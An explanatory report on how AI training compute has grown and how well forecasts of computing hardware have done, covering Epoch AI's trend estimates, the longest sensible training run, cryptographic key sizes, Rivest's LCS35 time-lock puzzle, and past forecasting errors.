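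No single project gets the whole stock of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half. A single training run uses far less than a developer's total. All of OpenAI's chips, at 40% utilisation for 100 days, would perform 5.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than ten times the estimate for training Grok 4. AI companies use many of their chips to answer customers' requests. Denain and Wu point out in an article for Epoch AI that the companies also run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release, so the final run is only the last step of a much larger project.

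One project's computation can grow faster than the world's if its share of the total rises. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. That can continue only until the leading companies use most of the chips, and after that a company's computation can grow only as fast as the total supply.

### How fast has training compute grown?

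Epoch AI's November 2026 update puts growth in the training compute of leading language models at a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, or about 10,000 over the whole period. This estimate is based on models that were among the five largest by training compute. Its 90% interval runs from 4 to 6 times a year. Over six years, those limits compound to about 4,100-fold and 47,000-fold, which differ by a factor of about 11. For notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, Epoch AI estimates a slightly lower rate of 4.4 times a year.

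To find out what drove the growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the peak speed of each chip. It used 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

| Yearly factor | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.69× | Number of chips in a run |
| 1.53× | Length of the run |
| 1.41× | Peak speed of each chip |
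| 3.65× | The three factors above, multiplied |
| 4.27× | Chips × length × speed, for models with all three figures |
| 4.17× | Training compute, estimated directly |
| 5× | Training compute of leading language models since 2020 |

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The growth factors for more chips and faster chips multiply to 2.4, which fits Epoch AI's separate finding that the speed of leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019.

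The three factors multiply to only 3.65, below the direct estimate of 4.17, mainly because of missing data. Developers often publish one figure and not another, so each trend is based on a different set of models. Suppose two models are each trained for twice as long as their predecessors on chips of the same speed, one with twice as many chips and the other with three times as many. Their training compute grows fourfold and sixfold, for a geometric mean of 4.9. If the second developer doesn't publish its chip count, the measured growth is 2 for training time and 2 for chip count, which multiply to 4. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures and multiplied them for each model first, growth came to 4.27 times a year, and the difference from the direct estimate was no longer statistically significant.

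The list also omits utilisation, which seems to have risen about 1.1 times a year, because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. The remaining difference, between 4.17 and 5, comes from comparing different groups over different periods: the ten largest models of any kind since 2018, and the five largest language models since 2020. Over a five-year forecast, 4.17 times a year gives about 1,260-fold growth, while 5 times a year gives 3,125-fold.

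The decomposition also shows that one part of the trend, the growth in run length, can't last long. If a run took 100 days today and runs kept getting 1.53 times longer each year, a run in five years would take about 840 days, and much better chips would come out before it finished. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth in computation would fall from 4.17 times a year to 2.7.

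### What do we know about the newest models?

The trend is less certain after early 2025 because leading companies publish little about their latest models. Some earlier estimates for closed models were also indirect. For example, Epoch AI inferred the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from its scores on standard tests and rated the estimate as low precision. This method assumes that models with similar scores used similar amounts of computation. It becomes less reliable when training methods change, and you can't use its estimates to show that more computation produces better scores.

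Training methods did change, and OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5 earlier that year. Most training compute used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Around September 2024, developers found ways to get much more out of post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason through problems. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training could match spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the old kind. OpenAI could therefore get a better model from a smaller training run, and it was under pressure to release one quickly.

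Training compute can therefore follow very different trends for the largest run and the best model. At 5 times a year, it would grow 56-fold in two and a half years. Yet in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much computation as GPT-4. Some models used more, but they did not clearly beat the others. Anyone forecasting AI abilities from the 5-times trend should check that it describes the models they care about.

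The result also depends on what counts as training. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development, which includes experiments as well as final runs, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Developing GPT-5 may therefore have taken more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5. If a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the computation used to train the larger one.

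In the same analysis, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has since said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The prediction is therefore probably right, but calculating the total compute also requires the running time and utilisation. Reported chip counts can also be wrong. The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which at 72 GPUs per rack would mean 7.2 million GPUs, more than four times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 even if each GPU were only as fast as an H100.

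For other closed models of 2026, there are only outside estimates. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ FLOP. It starts from a cluster drawing 300 megawatts, enough for about 200,000 H100s, and assumes 8-bit arithmetic and three months at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same total for a 2026 model that is "probably Mythos 5". Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 in July 2025 would have reached that level in February 2026, so the estimate is close to the trend. But it can't confirm that the trend has continued, because it applies the buyer's formula to guessed inputs, and assuming 16-bit arithmetic would alone halve the result.

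Companies' total spending is easier to track than their individual training runs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. This is good evidence that the leading companies' computing budgets are still growing quickly. It is weaker evidence about their next training runs, because the same money also pays for serving customers.

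## How have hardware forecasts been used to plan long searches and calculations?

Planners have used forecasts of hardware growth to decide when to start calculations that will take years, because a faster machine bought later may finish first. People who design codes have used them to decide how long a calculation has to be so that nobody finishes it before a given date.

### When waiting finishes the job sooner

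Five researchers at the University of Arizona worked out the best time to start in a half-joking paper of 1999. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, imagine someone with a fixed budget who buys one computer and runs one job on it. The job would take *t*₀ years on the best machine the money buys today, and the speed that money buys grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.72) every *t*c years. This *t*c is the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. A buyer who waits *s* years and then starts will finish after

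*s* + *t*₀ × e^(−*s*/*t*c) years.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month but also shortens the run. At first the run gets shorter by *t*₀/*t*c months for each month of waiting, so waiting helps only if *t*₀ is greater than *t*c. The saving shrinks as the wait gets longer, and it exactly offsets the delay when the run on the new machine would take *t*c. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

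*s* = *t*c × ln(*t*₀/*t*c).

If speed doubles every 18 months, *t*c is 26 months, and any job that would take less time than that on current hardware should start at once. A job that would take 41.2 months finishes soonest if the user waits a year and then computes for 26 months, which saves about three months.

The table applies the formula to a job that would take ten years on today's machine. The last row uses the doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for general-purpose processors from 2015 to 2022.

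| Doubling time | *t*c | Best wait | Length of run | Finish after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 8.0 years |
| 21 years | 30 years | none | 10 years | 10 years |

Doubling times of 1.5 and 3 years give almost the same best wait, but the finishing dates are two and a half years apart. Suppose the planner expects a doubling every 1.5 years and waits 3.3 years, but speed actually doubles every three years. The job will finish within a week of the earliest possible date at that rate, so the decision to wait was fine even though the predicted date was badly wrong. But if the doubling time turns out to be 21 years, the job will finish after 12.3 years, including the wait, which is later than if the planner had started at once.

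In *Simulations*, a paper on the pitfalls of simulating molecules, Frenkel (2012) derived the same result by imagining a race between two research groups, one that starts at once and one that waits for a faster computer. He concluded that it isn't useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take it several years. He also called it somewhat unrealistic to assume that nobody upgrades the machine during the run, and warned that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point.

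If the user could keep moving the job to the newest machine at no cost, there would be no reason to wait, and the ten-year job would take 3.7 years at a doubling time of 1.5 years. Gottbrath and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the buyer spends the whole budget on one machine. Their formula also gives no value to early results. That suits a simulation that is useless until it ends, but a search for one item among many might succeed on the first day.

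### The longest sensible training run

Training an AI model involves the same trade-off, except that developers often have a release date in mind rather than a fixed amount of work. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, an analysis for Epoch AI, asked when a developer should buy chips to get the most computation by a deadline *T*. If the developer starts at time *S*, each dollar buys

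*H*(*S*) × (*T* − *S*),

where *H*(*S*) is the speed per dollar of the chips on sale at that time. If *H* grows as e^(*gt*), the best length for the run is 1/*g*, which is *t*c again. At the 2.46-year doubling time that Epoch AI had found for GPUs, the limit was about 3.6 years. A developer who trained for longer would get less computation by the deadline than a rival who started later on better chips.

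Algorithms also improve and companies' budgets grow while a developer waits. With a fixed set of chips, the limit is one divided by the sum of the growth rates. Sevilla and colleagues used growth rates of 0.281 a year for chips, 0.541 for algorithms and 1.03 for budgets.

| What improves | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
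| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | No | 6.5 months |

A growing budget is a reason to delay a training run only if the developer can't use the new money to add chips after the run starts. Even developers who can add chips may have to keep the training method they began with, so algorithmic progress is still a reason to wait.

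A developer without a deadline could train for longer and release a better model later. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so in any given quarter the model trained with the most computation will come from a company whose run was close to the best length. This is a good argument about the largest runs, but it applies less well to the best models, since GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with what was probably a smaller run.

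Sevilla and colleagues expected real runs to be shorter than the limits they calculated, because hardware fails during long runs and uncertainty about future progress makes it risky to commit to one. Developers who rent chips have an even stronger reason to wait, because they can rent a very large number for a short time just before the deadline.

Epoch AI has since updated the estimate, using growth of 1.35 times a year in hardware price-performance and 3 times a year in algorithms. The new limit on training time is 12/(ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Among 38 leading language models released since 2020, training time grew about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, it would reach the limit around May 2027 (August 2025 to September 2029). After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at its past rate.

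The hardware forecast has little effect on this limit. If chips stopped improving, the limit would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Raising the rate of algorithmic progress from 2 to 6 times a year, the range Epoch AI gives, lowers the limit from 12.1 to 5.7 months. A planner who wants a better estimate of the longest useful run should therefore start by improving the estimate of algorithmic progress.

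### Choosing keys to outlast an attacker

A secret key of *b* bits has 2ᵇ possible values. If a cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try keys until one works, which takes half of them on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so it offsets one doubling of the computation available to the attacker. To choose a key length, a designer has to forecast how many times that computation will double while the information must stay secret.

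Lenstra and Verheul, in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, published in 2001, turned this into a formula. They started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher of 1977 with a 56-bit key, and assumed that it was secure enough for commercial use until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. The budget figure came from the growth of the American economy without adjusting for inflation. The key length needed in year *y* is

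56 + (*y* − 1982) × (12/18 + 1/10) bits.

Better hardware adds two thirds of a bit a year, and bigger budgets add a tenth of a bit. For 2026, 44 years after the starting value of 56 bits, the formula gives 56 + 44 × 0.767 = 89.7, which rounds to 90 bits.

Lenstra and Verheul checked their hardware growth rate against designs for machines that search for DES keys. Scaling down a 1980 design gave a $1 million machine that would take 100 days. Thirteen years of growth at their rate would cut this to about six hours, close to the 3.5 hours of a detailed design that Mike Wiener published in 1993. The match was worse for 1998, when a $130,000 machine should have found a key in 4.6 hours but the one engineers built at that price took 112 hours. Lenstra and Verheul attributed the gap to the machine's small scale, and reported that doubling the budget would have quadrupled its speed.

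They expected readers to object to the 18-month doubling time. Some people already thought Moore's law would end around 2012, while others found it too pessimistic for large machines. But a designer can allow for an error in the growth rate by making the key somewhat longer. If computing power per dollar had doubled every three years since 1982, a 76-bit key would be enough for 2026, and if it had doubled every year, the key would need 105 bits. Those 29 extra bits cover an increase in the attacker's computing power by a factor of almost 700 million.

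Official advice now includes a large margin. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 112 bits until 2030 from the American standards agency NIST, and 128 bits from the French and German agencies. Under Lenstra and Verheul's default assumptions, 128 bits would last until about 2075. With a doubling every year, they would still last until 2047.

The budget assumption looks weaker than the hardware assumption. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that the hardware for a one-day attack on a 90-bit key in 2026 would cost at least $841 million, which they considered out of reach for anyone attacking commercial data. Anthropic alone now spends more than ten times that amount on computation and infrastructure in a quarter. AI chips are a poor substitute for machines built to search for keys, but the comparison shows that the largest computing budgets can grow much faster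 than the economy.

Lenstra and Verheul also had to forecast better methods of attack. RSA, a widely used public-key system, is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key. Factoring methods had improved about as fast as hardware over the previous 25 years, so they assumed that better methods would halve the work every 18 months, on top of the growth in computing power. Because factoring is much faster than trying every key, each extra bit adds less protection. In their table, the RSA key needed grows from 2,174 bits in 2025 to 2,236 in 2026, or about 43 bits for each halving of the time an attack takes. They left out quantum computers, and noted that a large enough one would break RSA completely, which no forecast of ordinary hardware could allow for.

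### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In 1999, Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, set a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Its solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted solving it to take about 35 years. A designer of keys can add a few bits to be safe, but Rivest couldn't do the same because too much extra work would have kept the capsule shut long after that.

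The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a fixed 616-digit number *n* and keeps the remainder, then repeats this about 79.7 trillion times. The Register's *Self-taught Belgian bloke cracks crypto conundrum that was supposed to be uncrackable* (2019) gives a small example with *n* = 253 and ten squarings:

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers would be no faster than one. Nobody knows a practical way to skip the squarings without the two primes whose product is *n*. Rivest knew them, so he could take a shortcut. In the example, 253 = 11 × 23, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 10 × 22 = 220 steps. Ten squarings give 2¹⁰²⁴, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, so 2¹⁴⁴ gives the same answer, 71.

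The puzzle therefore depended on a forecast of how fast a single chip could do one squaring after another. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a talk given after the puzzle was solved, Rivest recalled an estimate of 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. He had expected speed to grow by 22% a year until 2012, a factor of 13, and then by 7.5% a year until 2034, a further factor of five. The first rate came from the semiconductor industry's 1997 roadmap, which projected clock speeds of about 10 GHz in 2012.

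Rivest assumed that the solver would move to the fastest available chip every year, which is easy because the solver only has to copy one number to the new machine. A solver who started late would lose little progress, because the early chips were so slow. At Rivest's growth rates, a solver who began in 1999 would have done only about 15% of the work by 2016.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, began around then. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) dates his solution to 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computation. Fabrot used an ordinary desktop processor and GMP, a free library for arithmetic on very large numbers. In a message quoted in *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35* (Åberg, 2019), he put his speed at a billion squarings in about 22 minutes, or about 760,000 a second. Rivest's forecast implies about 53,000 a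 second in 2016 and 66,000 in 2019, so Fabrot's computer was more than eleven times as fast as Rivest had expected.

The starting speed does not explain the error. Fabrot (2019), writing in the same discussion, calculated from later tests that a 500 MHz chip of 1999 would have managed about 3,600 squarings a second. Clock speeds rose less than forecast, which should have made the puzzle last longer. Fabrot's chip ran at about 4 GHz, well short of 10 GHz. With only this eightfold increase over 500 MHz and no other improvement, his run would have taken over a century.

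The forecast failed because Rivest treated clock speed as a measure of how fast a chip could do the squarings. A 500 MHz chip doing 3,000 squarings a second uses about 167,000 clock cycles for each one. Fabrot's processor needed about 5,150, so it did 32 times as much work per cycle.

Tests by Torbjörn Granlund, GMP's lead author, help separate software gains from hardware gains. On an 800 MHz Pentium 3 from late 1999, a recent version of GMP ran about 2.7 times as fast as an old one (Granlund, 2019). In Granlund's timings with recent software on both machines, a modern chip running at up to 4 GHz was 52 to 63 times as fast as the Pentium 3. The higher clock speed accounts for a factor of five, and more work per cycle accounts for the remaining factor of 10 to 13.

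Much of that came from the move from 32-bit to 64-bit chips. A 64-bit chip splits a long number into half as many pieces as a 32-bit chip does, so multiplying two long numbers by the schoolbook method takes about a quarter as many multiplication steps. Granlund added that the multiplication instruction GMP relies on most had also become faster. The tests may slightly overstate the gain from chips, since he guessed that more work on the software could make it run 25% faster on the old chips.

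Rivest said afterwards that the estimate had been "within a factor of two", which is fair for the date, since the work was finished after twenty years instead of 35. The estimate of speed was off by much more, and the date also depended on when somebody started. Fabrot thought a modern processor with better use of GMP could have finished in about two years.

A second team, led by Simon Peffers, started about three years after Fabrot but finished only 25 days after him, on 10 May 2019. The team designed circuits for fast squaring and ran them on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. It computed for only two months, at about 15 million squarings a second, twenty times Fabrot's speed. This is very nearly the race that Frenkel described, but the late starter's advantage came from a specialised design rather than from three years of progress in ordinary processors.

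Rivest set a new puzzle in 2019 with 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as before. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), it should take at least 15 years to solve, though Rivest said in his talk that he had aimed for 50. At the FPGA team's speed, it would take about 150 years if each squaring took as long as in the old puzzle. Starting from that speed, a solver who kept upgrading would need to get about 27% faster each year to finish in 15 years, or 4% faster each year to finish in 50.

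## How accurate have past projections of computing power been?

Rivest's forecast of chip speed was too low by a factor of more than eleven after twenty years, which is fairly ordinary for a forecast that long. Researchers have tested the same kind of extrapolation on dozens of technologies, and their results give a rule for how quickly the error grows.

### Tests on many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of yearly costs and production figures for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer. For each technology, they picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data before it, forecast the later costs and measured the error. This method, known as hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a line to the whole record, because the formula is fitted without the costs it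 has to forecast.

They tested six formulas. Two of them matter most here. Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage every time the total number of units ever made doubles. If *t* is time in years and *x* is the total number made, the two laws are

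Moore: cost = *B* × e^(−*mt*)

Wright: cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*).

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was only slightly worse. The error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Another formula, which predicted cost from both time and total production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

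The two laws did about equally well for a reason that Sahal pointed out in 1979. If total production *x* grows exponentially, as e^(*gt*), then a cost that falls as e^(−*mt*) also falls as *x*^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. Production grew roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies, and the measured *w* was close to *m*/*g*. The data therefore can't show whether costs fall because time passes or because factories make more.

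This matters for any forecast in which production growth changes. Suppose the total computing power of all AI chips ever made grows 2.5 times a year while performance per dollar grows 1.49 times. Then *w* is ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.44, so each doubling of total production cuts the cost of computation by about 26%. If production growth then slowed to 1.2 times a year, Moore's law would still give 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, but Wright's law would give about 8%. The inputs come from only a few years of data, so this example is not a forecast, only an illustration of how far the two laws' predictions can differ.

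A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

### How fast errors grow

Nagy and colleagues found that errors grow more than proportionally with the length of the forecast. Using solar electricity costs up to 2009, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

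Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the error. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They modelled the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where μ is the average yearly change and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. With an ordinary trend line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because the forecaster expects cost to return to the line. In a random walk, cost carries on from wherever the bad year left it. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the average yearly change for each year ahead.

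If the forecaster has *m* past yearly changes and the shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate over time. The second comes from uncertainty about the average rate, since an error in the rate causes a larger forecast error the further ahead you project. The two terms are equal when the forecast covers as many years as the record. For a twenty-year forecast, they are 20 and 11 if the rate is estimated from 37 yearly changes, but 20 and 80 if it is estimated from only five.

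Farmer and Lafond tested this with 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a parameter θ for this correlation, which changes the variance to

*K*² × [−2θ + (1 + θ² + 2θ(*m* − 1)/*m*) × (τ + τ²/*m*)] / (1 + θ²).

With θ = 0.63, the formula fitted the errors well at nearly every distance. The fit to their overall size is no surprise, because θ was chosen to match the errors. But a single value of θ could easily have failed to match the way errors grew over twenty different distances.

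Forecasts based on longer records were more accurate, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record available for enough of the technologies. Beyond eleven years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, which suggests that computing is harder to forecast, since computer hardware was among the fastest improvers in the data.

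Applying the formula to transistors gives an idea of how wide a forecast range for computing hardware should be. Transistor costs fell by 39% a year on average (μ = −0.50), with *K* = 0.24 and 37 yearly changes. The second row of the table applies the same formula to AI chips, using the 41% yearly growth in 16-bit performance per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over eighteen years. It assumes that this growth varies as much from year to year as the change in transistor costs did.

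| Gain per dollar | Ten years: central forecast | Ten years: 95% range | Twenty years: central forecast | Twenty years: 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 150× | 16× to 1,400× | 22,000× | 630× to 770,000× |
| AI chip performance | 31× | 2.6× to 370× | 960× | 15× to 60,000× |

For AI chips, the ten-year range runs from one-twelfth of the central forecast to twelve times it. This is equivalent to average growth of between 10% and 81% a year, compared with Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% for 2023–2025.

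### Errors about chips

A forecaster in 2005 who extended the 1.5-year doubling time that Coyle and Hampton found for general-purpose processors would have expected computing power per dollar to grow about 100-fold by 2015. It grew about eightfold, so the forecast would have been 13 times too high. That error is slightly outside the ten-year range for transistors, although a forecaster with only five years of data should have given a wider range.

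Supercomputers fell behind their trend too, but by less. The fastest machines passed a trillion FLOP/s in 1997 and a thousand trillion in 2008. At that rate, the first exascale machine, one that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would have arrived in 2019. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached that speed in 2022. An error of three years on an eleven-year forecast is fairly good, though growth had slowed from about 87% to 64% a year.

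Kurzweil's forecast of cheap brain-scale computing did much worse. In a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that speed around 2023. At Epoch AI's average price for the end of 2025, $1,000 bought AI chips with a peak speed of about 9 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 230 times less than he forecast. At 49% growth a year, closing the gap would take nearly fourteen more years. This comparison understates the gap because it includes only the price of the chips, not the rest of the computer.

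Forecasters have also been too pessimistic about chips. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, who had done well in earlier forecasting contests, and the rest were experts on catastrophic risks. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, worked out what the superforecasters' answers implied about computing. About thirty superforecasters had answered each relevant question.

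The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, where FLOP counts total operations, not operations per second. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate was already 4.2 × 10¹⁸, six times as high and outside the superforecasters' 90% interval. Some participants started from outdated prices, an error that even an accurate growth rate could not have corrected, and unknowingly predicted that future chips would be worse value than chips already on sale.

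The superforecasters also expected slow progress after 2024, with the price of computation halving every 4.1 years until 2050. Epoch AI's figures for GPUs were 2.5 years in 2006–2021 and 1.7 years in 2023–2025. Over the tournament forecast's 26 years, a dollar would come to buy about 1,350 times as much computation if the price halved every 2.5 years, compared with 81 times as much at 4.1 years. Under the random-walk formula, a gap of that size is well within the normal range, so two good years for chips don't show that the long-term forecast is wrong.

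### Errors about spending

Even a correct forecast of price-performance can give the wrong computing budget, because buyers may spend more or less than expected. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent three decades forecasting when computers would match the brain, writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations a second from the mid-1950s until about 1990. A computer of that speed cost a million dollars in the 1970s but only tens of thousands by the mid-1980s, so researchers had taken the gain as lower prices instead of higher speed.

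In 1974 Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take a trillion operations a second. Transistor prices had been falling a hundredfold every decade, and Intel had begun to put a whole computer on one chip. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million such chips within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade it was clear that nobody would fund such a project. He then assumed a budget like those of the American weapons laboratories, which put the date about twenty years away, but by the mid-1980s that budget seemed unlikely too. Both forecasts depended on a level of spending that AI research did not attract.

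The opposite happened in the 2010s. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI and Compute* reported that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. (Hadshar gives 3.6 months, or tenfold a year.) These figures describe past growth. Ryan Carey in 2018, and Lohn and Musser in 2022, took up the question of how long such growth could last.

Better chips could supply only a small part of the growth. If price-performance rises by 33% a year, as Epoch AI found for GPUs up to 2021, then tenfold annual growth in computation requires spending to grow about 7.6-fold every year. A developer who starts with a $10 million run would have to spend about $250 billion on a single run five years later, or about $500 billion if computation grew 11.5-fold a year. A trend like this has to end within a few years, even without a precise forecast of chips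 or budgets.

Growth in training computation did slow down. Hadshar cites later analysis, based on more data, that put the doubling time at about six months, and Epoch AI estimates that computation for leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. If computation had instead kept growing at the 2018 rate from 2020 to 2025, a training run at Grok 4's place on the trend would have used 33 times as much computation as Grok 4 did if the doubling time was 3.6 months, and 66 times as much if it was 3.4 months. A six-day difference in the doubling time therefore doubles the result after five years. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so at the same cost per unit of computation, the run would have cost $17 billion or $33 billion.

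The tournament's superforecasters made the opposite mistake, with a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022, so the forecast may have been too low before the tournament closed. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, so the participants could not have looked up its cost.

The error in the longer forecast is harder to excuse. The superforecasters' medians implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050, but training Grok 4 had already cost more than that in 2025.

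According to Hadshar, many participants estimated the current cost and then multiplied it by a modest factor. This method works well for quantities that change slowly, but badly when a few companies have just found a reason to spend far more and the cost was recently small enough to grow many times over before straining their budgets. Cotra, who reasoned from what companies would be willing to pay, had forecast $1 billion for 2025, which was too high by only a factor of about two.

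General forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the miss. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. On the computing questions, the experts' answers were closer to Cotra's by about a factor of ten, although most of the experts were not AI specialists.

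### Right about the hardware, wrong about AI

Grace (2015) points out that to predict when computers will match a brain, you need to know the price of hardware, how fast that price is falling, how much hardware it takes to do the brain's work, and how much someone will pay. Moravec estimated how much hardware it takes by comparing the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system, with computer programs that do a similar job.

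Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, sets out the calculation:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

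For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, which gave 10¹³. He wrote that, if the trend in computing costs continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Cutting the price from $10 million to $1,000 in twenty years requires price-performance to double every 18 months.

Moravec was cautious about the first date. By his account, Virginia Tech had a machine in 2004 that ran at over 10¹³ operations a second, built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The second date also looks safe, since the $1,000 of AI chips, though far short of Kurzweil's target, is about nine times as fast as Moravec's target.

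By 1998 Moravec had raised the requirement tenfold, to 10¹⁴ instructions a second, but he still expected $1,000 machines to meet it in the 2020s because progress had sped up. By his figures, the largest supercomputers of the time cost around $20 million and performed a few trillion instructions a second. At three trillion, $1,000 bought 1.5 × 10⁸ instructions a second, about 19 doublings short of the requirement. Those doublings would take until roughly 2017 at the one-year doubling time he saw in the late 1990s, or 2027 at the 18-month doubling time of the 1980s. The average AI chip of late 2025 came within about 12% of the requirement.

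This forecast was very accurate for one made 27 years ahead, though partly by luck. Moravec counted the instructions of general-purpose computers, while the AI chip reaches its speed only in 16-bit matrix multiplication, which happens to be what neural networks need.

Moravec was less accurate about how the hardware would be used. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) forecast a first generation of general-purpose robots between about 2000 and 2010. They would need a billion operations a second, and would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook meals from fresh ingredients. By 2004 the company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by sight with about that much computing power on board. The hardware had arrived on time, but by 2010 nobody was selling a robot that could do these chores.

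*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* uses an imaginary conversation with Moravec to explain why the second step is so much harder. The date of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the available computing power follows a regular graph. The amount required changes as researchers learn more, and forecasters can't get a date from the graph without knowing that amount.

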